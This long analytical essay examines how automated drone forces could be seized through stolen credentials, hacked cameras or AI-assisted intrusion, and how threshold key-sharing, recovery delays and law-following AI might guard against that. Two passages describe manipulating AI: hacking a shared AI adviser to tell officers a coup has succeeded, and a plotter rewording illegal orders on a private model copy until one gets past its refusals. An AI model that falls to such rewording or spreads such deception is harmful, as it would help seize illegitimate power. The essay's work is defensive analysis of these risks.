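Russia's own internet regulator also interfered with the army's communications that month, apparently without meaning to. It slowed down Telegram, the messaging app that many Russian units used to send coordinates and organise air defence. The government later postponed the restriction in the war zone. The regulator has no troops, but a faction that ran it could disrupt the army's communications on purpose.

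### Two stolen keys

The best evidence that one key can open many systems comes from two civilian break-ins, at DigiNotar and Microsoft. In both, an intruder was able to use keys that make trusted digital signatures. DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company whose signature web browsers rely on to confirm that a site is genuine. Microsoft's email service gives each user a digital pass after login and accepts any pass with the right signature.

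| | DigiNotar, 2011 | Microsoft, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What the intruder could forge | Certificates for websites | Passes to email accounts |
| Known extent | 531 false certificates | 22 organisations |
| People affected | About 300,000, nearly all in Iran | More than 500 |
| Earliest known intrusion | 17 June | 15 May |
| First noticed | 19 July, by DigiNotar | 15 June, by a customer |
| Days unnoticed | 32 | At least 31 |

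The security firm Fox-IT investigated the first case for the Dutch government, and *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) sets out the firm's findings. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion when a broken automatic check started working again and showed certificates that didn't match the company's records. It cancelled the ones it found and by the end of July thought the matter was closed, but it had missed a certificate for Google.

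Somebody then used that certificate to intercept the traffic of people in Iran who thought they were connected to Google, which may have exposed their email and passwords. The SANS Internet Storm Center dates this from 4 August. On 28 August a Gmail user posted a warning his browser had shown him, and DigiNotar cancelled the certificate the next day. The investigators could never establish how many other fraudulent certificates existed, because the intruder controlled the servers that held DigiNotar's logs and had tampered with the logs.

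Getting rid of the compromised keys was slow too. The Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, but some of the certificates that government offices relied on stayed valid until the 28th, after the company had gone bankrupt. A ruler who learns that a plotter has his root key faces a similar problem, because the machines he needs immediately accept only the credentials he has to cancel.

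The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, describes the second theft. Microsoft had created the stolen key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but that year it stopped replacing keys of this type altogether after the manual process contributed to a major outage. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw made business and government email accept it too, so it could open almost any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

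A hacking group linked to China used the key to read the email of US officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to Beijing, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department detected the intrusion because it paid for a premium licence that included a log of mailbox access, and its staff had written their own alert for unusual entries. Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft of the key, including an insider and a quantum computer. When the board finished its review in March 2024, the company still didn't know how or when it had lost the key.

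These cases strongly support line 1. They probably exaggerate how much access a typical stolen key gives, because thefts that give little access rarely get detailed reports. They also leave out thefts that nobody noticed, so a month may underestimate how long a careful thief can go undetected.

A coup carried out with stolen credentials couldn't stay hidden for a month. A spy reading an ambassador's email tries to leave no visible change, but drones surrounding a palace would reveal the theft within minutes. Plotters could still use a month of undetected access to prepare. They could copy a key, test it on a drone in a warehouse and wait for the ruler to go on holiday, unless the credential expires first.

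Neither case supports line 3. Both owners kept enough control to cancel what the intruders had forged, and Microsoft shut the intruders out within about ten days of the State Department's call. But these intruders were spying, and locking out the owner would have exposed them. The Stryker attackers, who reportedly made themselves a new administrator account, more closely resemble a faction that wants to keep what it has taken.

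### What a captured camera network gives away

Whoever captures a camera network learns where people live, whom they meet and which guards are on duty, but gains no troops to command. The cameras go on working normally for their owner.

On 28 February 2026 a joint American and Israeli airstrike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Israel had tracked him with the help of Tehran's own street cameras, according to two anonymous sources in *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent*, an Associated Press investigation (Kang and Mednick, 2026). One was an intelligence official with knowledge of the operation. The other, who had been briefed on it, said Israel had been receiving data from almost all of the city's traffic cameras for years. At least one camera showed where people parked near the leadership compound, and software helped work out their addresses, their routes to work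 and who protected them.

The Israeli prime minister's office didn't respond to the agency's questions. The Financial Times had already published a similar account. The cameras were only part of the intelligence. Berman's *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* notes the newspaper's report that the CIA had human intelligence on Khamenei. A former Israeli security officer told Kang and Mednick that cameras matter most for confirming a target's identity just before a strike. It is hard to say whether the attack would have failed without the cameras.

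Iran's leaders had plenty of warning that outsiders could get into their cameras. Exiles leaked footage from inside Evin prison in 2021, and a year later another group claimed to have hacked more than 5,000 cameras around Tehran. In September 2025 a senior member of parliament said publicly that all the cameras at the city's intersections were "in the hands of Israel". The government kept its cameras running, presumably because it needed them against protesters. A ruler who depends on surveillance may find it very hard to switch off, even when he knows that someone else has access to it.

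Government camera networks are usually closed to the public internet, but this protects them less than it should. Matt Brown, a security researcher interviewed for Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*, suspects that Tehran's cameras were on such a network. He explains that getting into the network is the hard part, and that the cameras inside often have no passwords because designers assume no intruder will get that far. Some newer cameras also send a numerical description of each face with the picture, so an intruder does not have to do the identification work himself.

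A domestic faction could exploit a surveillance system more easily than Israel did. The interior minister's staff already have accounts and an ordinary reason to look up the ruler's car. They could also remove a regiment from the watch list for one night, which a foreign spy would have little reason to do. This access would give them a large advantage in finding people, but they would still need somebody to make the arrests. Israel could find Khamenei, but it couldn't give orders to his soldiers, and a faction with only surveillance access would have the same limitation.

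### What could stop a captor

The natural defence is to avoid a uniform force. Forethought recommends buying military AI from several independent suppliers, and a ruler could go further and give each group of drones its own keys and software. How much this helps depends on how many groups the plotters need to control. Suppose there are five groups, and the plotters learn nothing about the others by breaking into one.

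| Chance of breaking into any one system | One uniform force | Any one of five is enough | Three of five needed | All five needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 6% | 0.03% |
| 60% | 60% | 99% | 68% | 8% |

If a single group can seize the palace, dividing the force into five makes the ruler less safe, because a mistake with any one group could lose him the palace. If plotters need three of the five, division protects him well against a weak attacker but makes him slightly less safe against a strong one. He could improve his odds by keeping each group too small or too far away to take the palace alone.

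Real systems are also less separate than their owners think. DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments, but its firewall allowed many exceptions, and the intruder got into all eight servers that managed certificates. Microsoft ran separate login systems for consumers and organisations, but a flaw let a key from the consumer system work in the one for organisations. Separation is still useful, but these failures suggest that a ruler should have somebody try to get from one system to another before he relies on it.

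Physical custody did better at DigiNotar, at least once. Its signing keys worked only after somebody activated them with a smartcard. The card for one server, which issued certificates for card payments in shops, reportedly stayed in a vault throughout the break-in. If so, the intruder could control that server but couldn't sign anything with its keys. But DigiNotar had no records of when staff had used the other cards, and some servers were automatically signing lists of cancelled certificates, which they could do only if their keys were active. Custody suits a root key that somebody needs twice a year, but it does little for the duty major's key, which has to be available for routine work.

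Anyone who captures the credentials also has to deal with people who can switch machines off by hand. When intruders got into the Russian drone group's servers, the group told its service centres to stop using the laptops, which required no cryptography. The ground crew around the palace can likewise stop the drones by refusing to change their batteries. Plotters can get around this by striking when the batteries are full and finishing quickly. The crew would also have to decide which side had sent the drones while both sides claimed to speak for the ruler, and if they guessed wrong, they would ground the drones defending him.

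People have often noticed when something was wrong, including staff at DigiNotar and the State Department, the Gmail user, and Turkey's General Dündar, who warned his units. His warning mattered because soldiers could act on it. If an officer realises that the capital's drones are obeying commands authenticated with a stolen key, warning other people will not by itself stop the drones. He can help only if he can reach a shut-off switch or someone with the power to cancel the key.

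Rivals with forces of their own are the most serious obstacle at present, because every state still has far more armed people than armed machines. A faction that captured a few hundred drones would still face an army. But the drones would now deter officers from opposing the captor, as they did for the ruler when he held the key, so the captor might get the benefit of a human army without capturing it.

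Forethought describes a hypothetical scenario that would strengthen this effect. Most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and a few senior officials hack it to tell all of them at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This would serve the same purpose as the plotters' radio broadcast but be more persuasive, because each officer would hear it privately from a source he consults every day. It would work less well on officers who called each other to compare what they had been told.

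### What stronger AI hacking changes

Until recently, breaking into several well-defended systems on the same night took a large team of specialists, which most factions don't have. In early 2026, Sammy Azdoufal used the AI programming tool Claude Code to write an app for steering his DJI robot vacuum cleaner with a PlayStation controller. The app turned out to control about 7,000 of the machines, TechRadar reports. DJI's security was poor, so the incident is weak evidence of how AI would fare against an army, but it shows how far one person can now get without looking for a flaw. Fortune (2026) raises the possibility of an AI agent taking over a whole community's home cameras in the same way.

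The strongest models are far more capable than that. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos, one of its 2026 models, from public release because of what it could do to other people's software. Britain's AI Security Institute found that it could find and exploit flaws and carry out multi-stage attacks by itself. If the cryptographic flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 extend to the signatures a force relies on, an attacker may not need to steal the key.

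A strong model would let a faction involve fewer people. Two officers using one might do the work of twenty specialists, any of whom could have talked. The model would also help with timing, because copies of it can work on five systems simultaneously and wait to act until all five are open. In the five-group example, these advantages might raise the plotters' chance against each system from 20 to 60 per cent, and their chance of getting at least three from 6 to 68 per cent.

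Forethought also expects the systems to have more in common. If one company's AI is much better than the others at designing weapons, it may design most of them, quickly and with the same software components. A few flaws could then give an attacker access to most of an army's machines, even if they come from different suppliers. This part of the argument assumes AI considerably better than today's and an army that has already automated, so it is a forecast that can't yet be tested.

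Better hacking barely weakens some physical defences. A model cannot reach a smartcard in a vault or put a battery back into a drone, so a ruler who takes the threat seriously should rely more on these defences and less on the separation between networks. Owners can also use the same models to find flaws in their own systems and repair them. Anthropic gave Mythos first to selected companies that run important software so they could do this before similar models spread. Forethought wants governments to use their strongest hacking systems in the same way before deploying automated forces widely.

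In a democracy, several agencies and companies might do that checking and compare results. In a single-party state, the best model would most likely go to one security ministry, and the ruler would have to ask its minister whether anybody could break into his drones.

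## Dividing, replacing and inheriting the power to command

A ruler who has only one minister's word that his key is safe could divide the power to command among several people. In what cryptographers call a threshold scheme, the machines accept an order only if at least t of the n key holders agree. A faction that captures one holder then cannot give orders, and the force still works if another holder is ill. The mathematics has held up since 1979. Finding key holders who could not all be arrested on the same night is harder, and settling who gets the key when the ruler dies is harder still.

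### How to split a key

In a textbook puzzle, eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With padlocks, they would need a separate lock for every possible group of five, with keys held only by the other six scientists. That makes 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, cited this puzzle and showed how to give each scientist a single number instead.

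Suppose the command key in a two-of-three scheme is the number 7. The ruler picks another number at random, say 3, and draws the line 7 + 3x. The ruler then calculates the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, keeping only the remainder after dividing each by 11, and gives the results, 10, 2 and 5, to three colleagues.

- If the first two colleagues meet, they see that the line goes from 10 to 2 in one step. That is a change of −8, which counts as 3 when only remainders matter. One step back from 10 is 7, the key.
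- The second colleague alone knows only that the line passes through 2 at x = 2. A key of 0 would fit a line with slope 1, a key of 1 would fit slope 6, and each of the 11 possible keys fits exactly one line. His share tells him nothing.

A three-of-five scheme uses a curve with an x² term, which takes three points to determine. Real keys have dozens of digits or more, but the method is the same.

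The ruler can also change the shares without changing the key. He draws a new line through 7, such as 7 + 5x, and hands out 1, 6 and 0. A plotter who stole the first colleague's old share (10) and the second colleague's new one (6) would calculate the wrong key, 3. But two dismissed colleagues who both kept their old shares could still work out 7, so a ruler who dismisses several holders at once has to replace the key.

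A holder can sabotage an order by submitting a false share. If the second colleague gives 3 instead of 2, the sum comes to 6, the order fails, and nobody can tell who lied. *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons, 1990) describes schemes that tolerate such errors but require extra shares. A scheme needs roughly four shares to keep two-person control, tolerate one false share, and confirm that the result is right.

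In Shamir's design, a device assembles the key for each signature and then destroys it. If somebody has tampered with the device, it can keep a copy, and splitting the key no longer protects it. A simpler method for drones is to give each holder a complete signing key and program the drones to require, say, three valid signatures out of five. The keys never have to be brought together, and the order shows who approved it. Sending three post-quantum signatures over a slow radio link takes about six seconds, compared with two seconds for one.

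### The odds of capture and failure

Suppose a faction has a 10 per cent chance of capturing each holder, whether by bribery, threats or theft, and each holder has a 10 per cent chance of being out of reach when an order is urgent. If all these chances are independent, the faction captures exactly two of three holders with probability 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027 and all three with probability 0.001. It therefore has a 2.8 per cent chance of gaining control of a scheme in which any two of the three holders can authorize an order.

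| Who must approve | Faction gains command | Ruler's side can't give an order |
|---|---|---|
| One key holder | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| The ruler and one of two others | 1.9% | 10.9% |

Shamir recommends schemes like those in the second and third rows, where the threshold is just over half. These do better than a single key in both columns. Requiring everyone to agree protects best against capture, but somebody is missing more than a quarter of the time.

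The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members design schemes for splitting keys, divided the key to the encrypted votes in its 2025 election among three trustees and required all three parts to decrypt them. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part, and the association had to void the election, according to Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. It is switching to a system that requires only two of the three parts, Slashdot reported.

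The table's weak point is its assumption of independence. In many autocracies a single service guards all the senior leaders, drives their cars and runs their telephones, and it may turn on them, as the Chinese leaders' guards did in 1976. Suppose such a service has a 5 per cent chance of joining the faction and so controlling every holder. The capture risk for three of five is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8 per cent, nearly seven times the figure in the table. Adding holders barely helps, since the risk would still be 5 per cent with 50 of 99.

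It helps much more to choose holders from organisations that don't answer to the same person. Simmons, who worked at Sandia, the laboratory that helped to develop the PAL, calls these groups compartments. His example is a treaty under which two Russians and two Americans must agree, and no number of Russians can make up for a missing American. Suppose an order needs two of three army holders and two of three police holders, and each service as a whole has an independent 5 per cent chance of going over to the faction. The faction then gets the army's approval 7.7 per cent of the time, but both approvals only 0.6 per cent of the time. The scheme fails 5.5 per cent of the time because too few holders are available in one service or the other. That trade-off may be worthwhile if the two services really are independent, but they probably aren't if a ruler has picked both commanders from his home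 province.

### The ruler's own share

Under a two-of-three scheme, the ruler's two colleagues can command his drones without him. This is useful if he has a stroke, but it also lets them depose him. He can instead insist that every order carry his approval and that of one other holder. On the figures in the table, this looks like a poor trade-off, because it cuts the capture risk only from 2.8 to 1.9 per cent while raising the chance that nobody can give an order from 2.8 to 10.9 per cent.

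But the ruler's colleagues sit on the same committee, talk every day and would both gain from his fall. If they always act together and there is a 10 per cent chance that they turn against him, the two-of-three scheme fails 10 per cent of the time, making it no safer than a single key. If the ruler's approval is also required, the scheme fails only when the faction captures him as well, or 1 per cent of the time. How much a ruler needs a veto therefore depends on how likely his colleagues are to conspire, which he can't find out by asking them.

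The veto also brings back the problem of Gorbachev's isolation in August 1991, because nobody loyal to the ruler can use the drones while plotters hold him prisoner.

Shamir describes an arrangement that many rulers would prefer. In a company that requires three shares to sign a cheque, the president could hold three, each vice-president two and each other executive one. The president can then sign alone, and the others can sign without him by pooling three shares. A ruler who adopted this arrangement would face both dangers, because a faction could take command by capturing him or by recruiting enough of his subordinates.

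### Who deals the shares

Somebody has to choose the secret line and hand out the points on it, and that person, the dealer, knows the key. Ingemarsson and Simmons (1991), in *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes*, call such schemes "autocratic" because they depend on one party whom everybody else trusts completely. In a real autocracy, the dealer would be the ruler or his chief technician, and either could keep a copy of the key while telling the committee that power was shared.

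Their alternative, which they call "democratic", needs no dealer. Each of three colleagues secretly picks a random number and enters it into the lock, and the sum of the three numbers becomes the key. At this point all three must agree to use the key, and none of them has had to trust anyone. Each colleague may then split his number between the other two, so that together they can stand in for him when he is away. If all three do this, the result is a two-of-three scheme.

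Ingemarsson and Simmons also point out that anyone who agrees to a two-of-three scheme trusts the other two, acting together, to use the key only when they should. So a ruler who wouldn't split his number under the democratic version shouldn't accept a two-of-three scheme from a dealer either.

### Two-person rules in nuclear forces

The US Air Force's two-person rule exists so that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act" on a nuclear weapon, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. Missile launch centres enforce it with two keys placed too far apart for one person to turn both in time. The rule applies at every level below the president, who can order a strike alone.

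Requiring three senior officers to agree to a launch, rather than two, may have prevented a nuclear attack in 1962. During the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges around the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter in Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, recounts that the captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but one of the three officers, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

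The chapter also describes a case where extra checkers made almost no difference. If one person misses an error one time in ten, five people checking independently should all miss it one time in 100,000. In 2007 five checks failed together at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, and a bomber flew to Louisiana with six live nuclear warheads that nobody knew were on board. The storage crew had worked from an outdated schedule, the ground crew hadn't looked through the inspection windows, the control centre hadn't looked up the serial numbers, and the navigator had checked only the wing without the warheads. Each of them seems to have relied on the rest. A committee that approves drone orders every day could easily start doing the same.

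At the top, several nuclear states are said to divide the decision, though the details are uncertain. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, describes the reported arrangements:

| Country | Who must agree | Open question or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Two of three: the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff | Whether one of the two has to be the president |
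| France | The president and a senior officer on his staff, who each hold half the codes | Whether the officer could start the process |
| China | The heads of two committees | One man heads both |
| Israel | The prime minister and the defence minister | When one person holds both posts, another minister steps in |

It is unclear whether Russia uses a two-of-three scheme, which would let the other two holders issue commands without the president, or one that always requires his share. China's arrangement shows how a check can disappear without any change to the rule. Israel reportedly uses a substitute minister, which is a sensible fix. A check can also disappear after a death, and Anderson's chapter warns that a deputy who inherits a commander's half of a key must not already hold the other half.

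### The internet's root key

The best-documented shared key in the world is probably the one that secures the internet's address book. When a computer looks up a website's address, it can check the answer through a chain of signatures that ends in one root key. Four times a year, staff of ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, meet outside volunteers in a secure room in Virginia or California and use the key to sign three months of records.

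IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to activate the device that holds the key. Rebuilding the master key that protects the backups takes five of seven shares. The holders must come from separate organisations, and none may work for the bodies that run the root. Each holder of a recovery share must prove once a year that he still has it. This check would have exposed President Clinton's missing card. Every officer's smartcard has the PIN 11223344, which is similar to the Minuteman zeros but much less alarming, because IANA publishes the PIN and the security depends on locked boxes and on getting the officers into the same room.

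With the earlier 10 per cent chances, a faction can capture a three-of-seven scheme 2.6 per cent of the time, and too few holders are available 0.02 per cent of the time. For five of seven, the figures are reversed. A drone force could therefore use a low threshold for routine work such as patrols, where the scheme should seldom fail, and reserve a high one for rare, dangerous powers that should be hard to capture, such as firing weapons or appointing commanders.

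Equipment can fail even when the key holders are present. In early 2020, holders had gathered for a ceremony when a safe wouldn't open. According to ICANN (2020), the organisers worried that the locksmith might not be able to keep going, that people shut in a windowless room might fall out, and that the holders might have to fly home before he finished. The ceremony took place four days late. A similar failure could delay a ruler's committee for four days, which is longer than most coups last.

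### Three signatures on a false order

The Bybit thieves got past a threshold scheme by altering a web page so that staff approved a false transfer. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain that at least three people had to approve any transfer from the wallet. The thieves broke into the computer of one developer at the firm that supplied the page and added a few lines of code that acted only when a Bybit signer was about to approve a transaction. The code swapped the transaction for another, collected the signature and put the original details back on the screen.

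Each signer also had a separate device that could, in principle, have revealed the swap. But the important part of the message was a string of computer code, and the signers approved it without checking the details, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. Bybit's AI system for spotting suspicious withdrawals didn't stop the theft either. It looked for unusual transactions, but the attack began on another company's machine.

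Suppose each signer has a 10 per cent chance of overlooking a false order. If three signers check it independently, all three will overlook it one time in a thousand. If they all rely on the same altered page, they are in effect one signer, and the chance rises to one in ten, or higher if the page is convincing. A ruler's committee would have this weakness if one ministry wrote its briefing and supplied its screens.

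Rivas and colleagues suggest two remedies that would suit drones. The first is to limit the kinds of instructions the system can run. Bybit's wallet could run almost any instruction, though the exchange mostly needed it to move money, and a simpler wallet would have produced orders that people could read. The second is an independent program that checks each approved order against fixed rules before carrying it out, much as Blycha and colleagues intend their interlock to do. Giving each signer a device from a different supplier would also help.

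### Many commanders instead of one committee

A ruler can also divide the force instead of the keys, so that each key commands only part of it. In April 2025 Forethought proposed that governments adopt a rule that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. The rule is stricter than a threshold on the most dangerous orders because it also covers the head of state.

The rule depends on how many machines are enough to seize power, and nobody knows that number. Suppose 100 armed drones are enough to seize a capital. A force of 600 then needs at least seven commanders with separate keys, each in charge of fewer than 100 drones. Ensuring that no two commanders could seize the capital together takes at least 13, and ensuring that no three could takes at least 19. These commanders would soon resemble the officers whom the drones replaced. That is roughly the purpose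 of the rule, but a ruler who bought drones to stop depending on officers would dislike it.

Separate forces and shared keys fail in different ways. For example, 600 drones might have three holders, each with the usual 10 per cent chance of capture.

| The faction gets | Any two of three holders command all 600 | Each holder commands 200 alone |
|---|---|---|
| At least 200 drones | 2.8% | 27.1% |
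| At least 400 drones | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All 600 | 2.8% | 0.1% |

If 200 drones are enough for a coup, separate keys are nearly ten times as dangerous as a shared one. Otherwise, separate keys are better, because a captured group faces 400 drones that still obey their own commanders. The groups may then fight in the streets, as rival human forces might, and could start sooner than soldiers would if the machines have no reluctance to fire on each other.

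A mixed rule that requires one signature for up to 20 drones and three for more can be evaded, because a plotter with one key could send out 20 drones six times. Individual drones have no count of how many others are in the air, so a central server has to keep track, and whoever controls that server controls the limit.

Forethought is writing about democracies, and admits that a powerful leader might remove such rules on his way to seizing power. It argues that leaders who don't yet know which of them will gain power should all want the rules. Members of a ruling committee are sometimes in that position, most obviously just after a ruler has died. Once one of them has won, he has little reason to keep the rules.

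### When the ruler dies

If a ruler who holds the only root key dies in June, his drones will keep accepting the credentials he signed. In the earlier example, the general's credential for the capital lasts until 31 December, so she could command there for six months. Nobody could dismiss her, because only the ruler could have signed the revocation. On 1 January the drones would stop obeying her and everyone below her, and nobody could appoint a replacement.

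The ruler has to arrange in advance for someone else to issue new keys after his death, and anyone who can do that can probably also do it while he is alive. If he loads an heir's key into the drones, the heir has a motive to remove him early. If the party's top committee can install a new root key, it can depose him whenever it has the votes. The drones' manufacturer could also install one through a software update, which would give a company director the power to choose the head of state.

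Simmons's "prepositioned" schemes reduce this danger. The holders receive their shares in advance, but even all the shares together are useless until a further piece of information activates them. A committee could hold its shares for years without being able to use them against the ruler. Different activating messages can also unlock different powers. One might only recall the drones, for example, while another installs a successor. But whoever keeps the activating message can block the succession by withholding it or start it early by sending it.

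A low threshold can also produce two commanders in a disputed succession. If three of seven committee members can appoint a new commander, two rival groups of three could each appoint one, and the drones would hold two valid appointments. With a threshold of four or more, this can't happen unless somebody signs for both sides. However, a higher threshold can cause deadlock. If the committee needs five votes and splits four to three, nobody inherits the force, although one side has a majority.

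A ruler's detention is harder to handle than his death, because his key still works and his captors may be using it. Letting a few people suspend the key, while requiring more to replace it, would allow a quick response but also make suspension easier to abuse. If any two of seven holders could order a pause, loyal colleagues could freeze the drones within minutes of hearing that something was wrong. But if a faction has a 10 per cent chance of capturing each holder, it has a 15 per cent chance of capturing at least two, and a pause may be all it needs if it has soldiers of its own.

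### The recovery route as the weakest credential

Suppose a three-of-five committee protects the command key, with a capture risk of 0.86 per cent, and the ruler's chief technician keeps a backup in case the committee loses its keys. If the faction has a 10 per cent chance of capturing the technician, its overall chance is 1 − 0.9914 × 0.9, or 10.8 per cent, which is slightly higher than if the technician alone held the key. An email account that lets its owner reset a forgotten password with a code sent to a phone has the same structure, because someone who controls the phone can get in without the password.

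The operators of the internet's root key avoided the obvious version of this mistake by making the key harder to recover than to use. But their policy also requires an emergency procedure in case too few holders can attend, and in 2020 they needed one. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) describes the options the board considered as covid closed borders. Only three of the seven holders for the Virginia site lived in the United States, so a ceremony there could not have gone ahead if one of them fell ill. The next choice was a ceremony in California with only local staff. The last resort was to stop signing altogether, which risked widespread internet failures.

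The board's plan led to the staff ceremony. According to Kühne, four holders passed their credentials to employees who acted as their surrogates. If a holder couldn't send his, the plan was to drill open his deposit box. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* stresses that each credential went to a different employee, that the holders took part remotely, and that anyone could watch online. These were good precautions, but the staff of one organisation still held more than the three credentials needed to activate the key, although the normal rules require every holder to come from outside it. The emergency was real, but a faction that controlled a country's airports could create a similar one on purpose.

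Wellerstein describes a proposal for American nuclear weapons with the same weakness. The president would need the consent of the next two people in the line of succession, but could act alone if they were out of reach. The exception makes sense against a foreign enemy, who could otherwise disable the system by killing one of the three. But in a domestic power struggle, it gives a president who wants to act alone a reason to cut off the other two's telephones.

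A compulsory delay makes a recovery route safer. ICANN explains that when it replaces the root key, the old key signs the new one, and computers that update automatically must then see the new key for 30 days before they trust it. A thief who tried to install his own key this way would have to leave it publicly visible for a month. According to DNS-OARC, an association of network operators, the latest replacement key appeared in January 2025 and was scheduled to take over in October 2026, with the old key to be revoked in January 2027.

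A ruler can't copy that 30-day delay exactly. If someone has stolen his key, he needs the drones to reject it within minutes. If he has died and the key is lost with him, nobody can use it to authorize a new one. A shorter delay, perhaps 48 hours, would at least give a ruler who is alive and free time to cancel a false report of his death. It wouldn't help a ruler locked in his holiday house, and the drones would need instructions for operating without a commander during the delay.

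### What machines should do when no valid order comes

A machine that receives no valid order can stop, continue its last task or accept another authority. ICANN prepared for all three in 2020. It could have stopped by suspending signatures, and the staff ceremony provided another authority. The staff also signed nine months of records instead of three, so the system could continue until 2021 without another ceremony.

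If a British missile submarine's commanders on land are killed, its officers have the authority to carry on without them. Anderson's chapter explains that the British government worried that an attack could kill everyone entitled to send the arming code, leaving a submarine unable to use its missiles. The officers therefore have what they need to arm the missiles in safes on board, along with a letter from the prime minister about when to use them. If the officers agree, they can fire. This relies on a crew that can read the letter and judge whether the country still exists. For a drone, a programmer would have to write the rules for that judgment beforehand.

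Anyone who can cut a drone's radio link can trigger whatever default its designer chose for lost contact. Jamming can ground drones that land by default, and it can keep an order to stop from reaching drones that continue attacking by default. If drones accept the interior minister's key after the ruler has been silent for a day, the minister has a reason to block the ruler's communications for that long.

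The least bad choice depends on what the machine does. Cameras can keep recording, since this adds little harm. Armed drones should probably lose permission to fire quite soon, because nobody can correct a mistake while the link is down, even though this weakens the ruler's defence. A substitute authority is safest when its powers are narrow and held by several people. A committee that could recall drones from the streets but never send them out would have less to gain from cutting the ruler off, though it could still leave his palace undefended.

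Continuing to carry out orders after a ruler dies is most dangerous when those orders harm people every day they stay in force. Suppose a ruler imposes a night curfew on the capital and dies the next morning, and the party takes three weeks to choose his successor. Human police officers would probably start ignoring violations after a few nights. Drones with a standing order would stop everyone they found outdoors at night for all three weeks, and nobody would hold a key that could cancel the order. If the order had been set to expire after 48 hours unless the ruler renewed it, the curfew would have ended within two days of his death.

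## Machines that can refuse an authenticated order

A drone that only verifies signatures would keep enforcing a dead ruler's curfew. But the drone, or the AI dispatcher that commands it, could run on a model that compares each order with the law and refuses those it judges unlawful. The system would still use signatures to verify who sent each order.

### Law-following AI

The most detailed proposal of this kind is *Law-Following AI*, by the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter. They want the law to require AI agents in high-stakes jobs, such as government work, to obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Such an agent would be loyal to the people it works for, but only within the law. They call agents without that limit "AI henchmen".

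Earlier writers mostly imagined programmers translating a few laws into code, which works for a speed limit but not for a phrase like "national emergency". Current models can read laws as lawmakers wrote them, and O'Keefe and his co-authors expect future agents to keep up with court rulings and consult lawyers in hard cases. Under their proposal, the agent would have legal duties but not the rights of a person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, identifies this as the proposal's central innovation.

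The usual alternative to a machine that refuses illegal orders is to sue or prosecute whoever gave them. That threat is weak in government, where immunity rules often protect officials and the state, and weaker still after a successful coup. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, therefore argue that before governments give an agent any power, they should verify that it will obey the law even when told not to. It remains an open question exactly when the law should require this, and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call the technology only "plausibly desirable".

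### The companies' own rules

Some AI companies already publish rules about when their models must refuse orders. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 has a short list of things they must never do, whoever asks, including helping a person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power over society. The document compares such a refusal to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters, and applies the rule to requests from Anthropic too. To judge legitimacy, Claude is supposed to consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold the new power to account, and whether the people involved are hiding what they do. Claude should refuse openly rather than sabotage the work. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some specialised models don't fully fit it.

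The late 2025 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a "chain of command", with OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the business using the model, then the user's. It bars the model from helping to persecute people, conduct mass surveillance or erode participation in civic life.

China's 2023 regulations on generative AI forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. A rule like this against illegitimate seizures of power protects whoever counts as legitimate, and in a single-party state the party decides who that is.

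### Could machines replace the soldiers who refuse?

If designers train the machines to refuse the orders that soldiers would have refused, the machines might restrain a ruler as soldiers did. The restraint could even be stronger, because a conscript fears prison and tends to join whichever side he expects to win, while a model that refuses to storm a parliament will refuse regardless of what other units are likely to do.

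Copies of a model differ from each other much less than soldiers do. On 29 October 1956, Israeli border police had orders to shoot anyone outdoors after curfew in a group of Arab villages, including farm workers who hadn't heard about the curfew. Officers in most of the villages let people go home. In Kafr Qasim, the police obeyed and killed nearly 50 people. A court later ruled that soldiers must refuse an order so plainly illegal that a black flag seems to fly over it. If one model had been in charge of every village, either everyone would have got home or hundreds might have died.

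A plotter can also test orders privately on a copy of the model. If each rewording of an illegal order has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting past the model's refusals, 50 attempts give him a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>) of finding one that works. He couldn't try 50 versions on a battalion, because somebody would soon report him. Designers could recreate that risk by having the model report serious refusals to someone outside the plotter's control, though a stolen copy on an isolated computer can't report anything.

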